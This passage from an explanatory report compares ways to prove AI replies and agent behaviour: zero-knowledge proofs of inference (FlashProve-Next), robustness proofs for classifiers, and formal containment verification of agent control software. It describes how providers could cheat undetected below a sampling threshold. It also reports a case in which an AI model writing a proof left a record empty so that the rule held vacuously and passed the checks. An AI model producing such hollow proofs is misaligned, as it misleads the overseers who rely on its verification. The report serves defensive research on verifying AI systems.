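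Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, proves replies from the model as it actually runs. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the model's weights, number format, hidden prompts and method of choosing words. Software records intermediate results while the model writes, and a separate program produces the proof afterwards. The system proves only a random sample of the steps to save work.

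| Test of FlashProve-Next | Model size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reply, 153 random checks | 0.6 billion parameters | Measured: 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as writing the reply |
| Complete reply, 6 random checks | 4 billion | Measured: 273 seconds, with too few checks for the full guarantee |
| One part of the calculation, with public weights | 30 billion | Measured: 1.5 seconds, but this doesn't prove a reply |
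| Larger models | 70 billion and above | Estimates for part of the proof, without a run |

Checking the first of these proofs took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the file was 8 megabytes. Song tried 13 kinds of cheating on the smallest model, including using a compressed copy, changing the system prompt and altering the reply. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest proof.

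Proving a reply costs 103 times as much as producing it, so few providers would prove every reply. Song suggests that providers commit to every reply and prove a random 1%, which would roughly double their total computing bill. A provider that cheated often would soon be caught, but a user who wanted proof for a particular reply would usually not get it.

Other researchers have looked for checks that need less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, but its guarantees are weaker. Companies are interested too. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Attestable's published benchmarks were early results from one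 H100 GPU.

### How much cheating FlashProve-Next allows

The random sampling leaves a large gap, because by default FlashProve-Next guarantees to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation in some category, or half of the chosen words, breaks the rules. It makes 51 checks in each of three categories. A provider that did half the work in one category wrongly would pass a single check half the time and all 51 with a chance of (1/2)⁵¹. Even after a billion attempts, its chance of getting a bad proof accepted would be less than one in a million.

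The guarantee does not hold below that threshold. Song states that a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still have its proofs accepted. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take about 1,008 checks instead of 153. Proving time rises roughly in line with the number of checks, so the proof for the smallest model would take about an hour.

The default makes sense for model substitution, because a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong. It suits safety claims poorly, because removing the word "not" from a sentence about a drug or an investment changes one word in a hundred and could do more harm than using a cheaper model. Proof-of-guardrail is much stricter, since changing a single character of the reply breaks the commitment.

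### Do hidden prompts stay hidden?

FlashProve-Next hides the provider's system prompt and the model's private reasoning. In one run, the proof covered an 11-token system prompt and 116 tokens of reasoning that the verifier never saw. That run took more than an hour on an earlier, slower version of the system. Song gives a mathematical argument that proofs from the earlier version leak nothing about the secrets, but lists the same argument for the faster version as unfinished.

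The hidden prompt is also part of the published commitment. A provider that changed the prompt would need a new identifier, so it couldn't secretly switch prompts between customers the way a developer using proof-of-guardrail can.

However, this protection covers only whoever runs the model. If ALICE rents a model, it sends its sales prompt to the model company as part of the request, and anyone who checks the proof needs to see the request. ALICE's customers could verify the reply only if ALICE showed them the prompt. To keep the prompt secret, ALICE would have to run an open model itself and include the prompt in its own commitment.

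FlashProve-Next also leaves separate safety filters out of its first version. A provider could commit to a filter's model under a second identifier and prove the filter's verdicts too, but this would take more computation.

The user still has to trust whoever supplies the identifier. The proof shows only that a reply came from the committed weights, and a dishonest provider could have committed to a poor model from the start. If the model's original maker publishes the identifier, a reseller's customers can check the reseller's proofs against it. That would help with the shadow APIs described earlier, whose operators could not produce proofs for a model they weren't running.

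### Proving that a classifier is stable

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use zero-knowledge techniques for a different purpose. Their system, PANDA, proves that a classifier gives the same verdict for every input within a certain distance of a chosen one, so an attacker could not alter the verdict by making only changes that small. Testing could not establish this, because the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

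The largest networks the researchers tested had 2.9 million parameters. Proofs took about four to six minutes on one processor core, and checking them took 10 to 14 seconds. The researchers timed only versions that don't hide the secret numbers, and they estimate that hiding them would increase proving times by only a small factor. PANDA is meant to hide the weights, but it reveals the network's layout. Hiding a system prompt doesn't come up, because classifiers don't have one.

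One of the test networks sorts medical questions into high and low risk, much as a simple guardrail might. Its proofs took about 23 seconds. But the smallest Qwen3Guard model has roughly 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the study. A stable verdict may also be wrong. For example, a guardrail that approves every text gives stable verdicts but wrongly approves any harmful text.

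### Rules that hold whatever the model does

Proofs about a run show that a program processed a particular question, but not what the program would do in cases nobody has tried. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove what an agent's control software would do in such cases, assuming nothing about the model. They treat the model as if an attacker could make it request any action the software recognises, in any order.

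They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building agents, with an interface that recognises four kinds of action. The software has to enforce three rules:

- It reads files only inside one folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

If the model requests a file outside the folder, the software refuses and nothing happens.

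Moon and Varshney first describe a simplified version of the control software and prove that it obeys the rules for every possible sequence of requests. They then prove that the detailed version starts in a matching state and that each of its steps matches a permitted step of the simplified one and keeps the two matched, so the detailed version can never break a rule. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both parts of the proof and then translates the program into the Python code that runs the agent.

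Such proofs used to take experts a lot of work. Here AI models wrote them, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens in each of four runs. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. The developer has to produce and check the proofs once for each version of the software, not for each reply.

For a hosted agent, the result fills a gap in proof-of-guardrail, which establishes only that *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*) for *some* secret agent *s*. Containment verification establishes that the actions *f* carries out obey the rules for *every* *s*. Whatever prompt ALICE wrote, an agent with a verified limit of $500 per payment would not send $501.

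The mathematical proof alone, though, doesn't show which program a remote server is running. The developer would also need to run the verified software in a TEE and supply an attestation. The user would then know that the verified software handled the request and can't break the rules. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Moon and Varshney built this combination, but it looks like the most promising use of both methods for agents that spend money or change data.

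### Which rules can containment verification not express?

The method works for rules about details of an action that a program can check exactly, such as a payment amount, an email address or a file name. It could also cover a fixed notice on every reply or a ban on a particular word. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because software can't judge these from the form of an action. Such a proof therefore couldn't show that ALICE's assistant gives balanced advice.

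*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes guardrails that rely on a language model, which make violations less likely but can't rule them out, from fixed rules, which can. The guarantee is therefore available only for the simplest rules, and the judgements that matter most to ALICE's customers still have an error rate.

Every action also has to pass through the verified software. If the approved list includes a tool that can run any command, the agent can follow the rule about approved tools and still delete files or send data anywhere. OpenClaw has such a tool, so verifying its control software would achieve little unless the developer removed or confined the tool. The proof also doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware.

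A correct proof can also be about the wrong thing. In one run, the AI model that wrote the proof found that a ready-made rule didn't fit the agent and left the relevant record empty. A rule about every item in an empty record is automatically true, so Dafny accepted the result, as did three extra checks meant to catch worthless proofs. Users would therefore still need someone to read the rules and confirm that they apply to what the agent does.

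### Which proof suits which claim?

ALICE's badge is meant to show that a fact checker examined each reply, and proof-of-guardrail still comes closest to proving that. It is also the easiest for a small developer to adopt, because it works with a rented model. Attestable Audits and FlashProve-Next both require the model's weights, so the company that makes the model would have to take part unless the developer ran an open model.

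A company that sells access to a secret model has more reason to choose an attested audit. Zero-knowledge proofs would suit customers who refuse to rely on any American chip maker or cloud company, once the proofs take little enough computation to use with large models. For an agent that makes payments, a verified limit protects users better than a proof that a fallible filter ran.

| | Proof-of-guardrail | Attestable Audits | Zero-knowledge proof of a reply (FlashProve-Next) | Containment verification |
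|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A public guardrail checked this reply | The model that wrote this reply earned a stated test score | The reply came from the committed model and prompt, within a tolerance of just under half by default | The control software enforces a rule for any request the model could make |
| What it hides | The developer's prompt and the rest of the private agent | The model, the test questions and the user's conversation | The weights, the provider's own prompt and the model's reasoning | Nothing by itself, but the proof doesn't require anyone to reveal the model or prompt |
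| Whom the user must trust | The hardware company, reviewers of the code and any outside model service | The hardware company and the auditor who chose the test | Whoever publishes the official identifier, and the cryptography | Whoever wrote the rule, the proof checker and the systems beneath the software; also the developer, unless a TEE shows that the verified software is running |
| Cost | About 30% slower; about $1,682 a year for the prototype's server | 2.2 times the same processor work in 2025; probably much less on protected GPUs | About 103 times as long as writing the reply, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens of AI work per run, and no proof for each reply |
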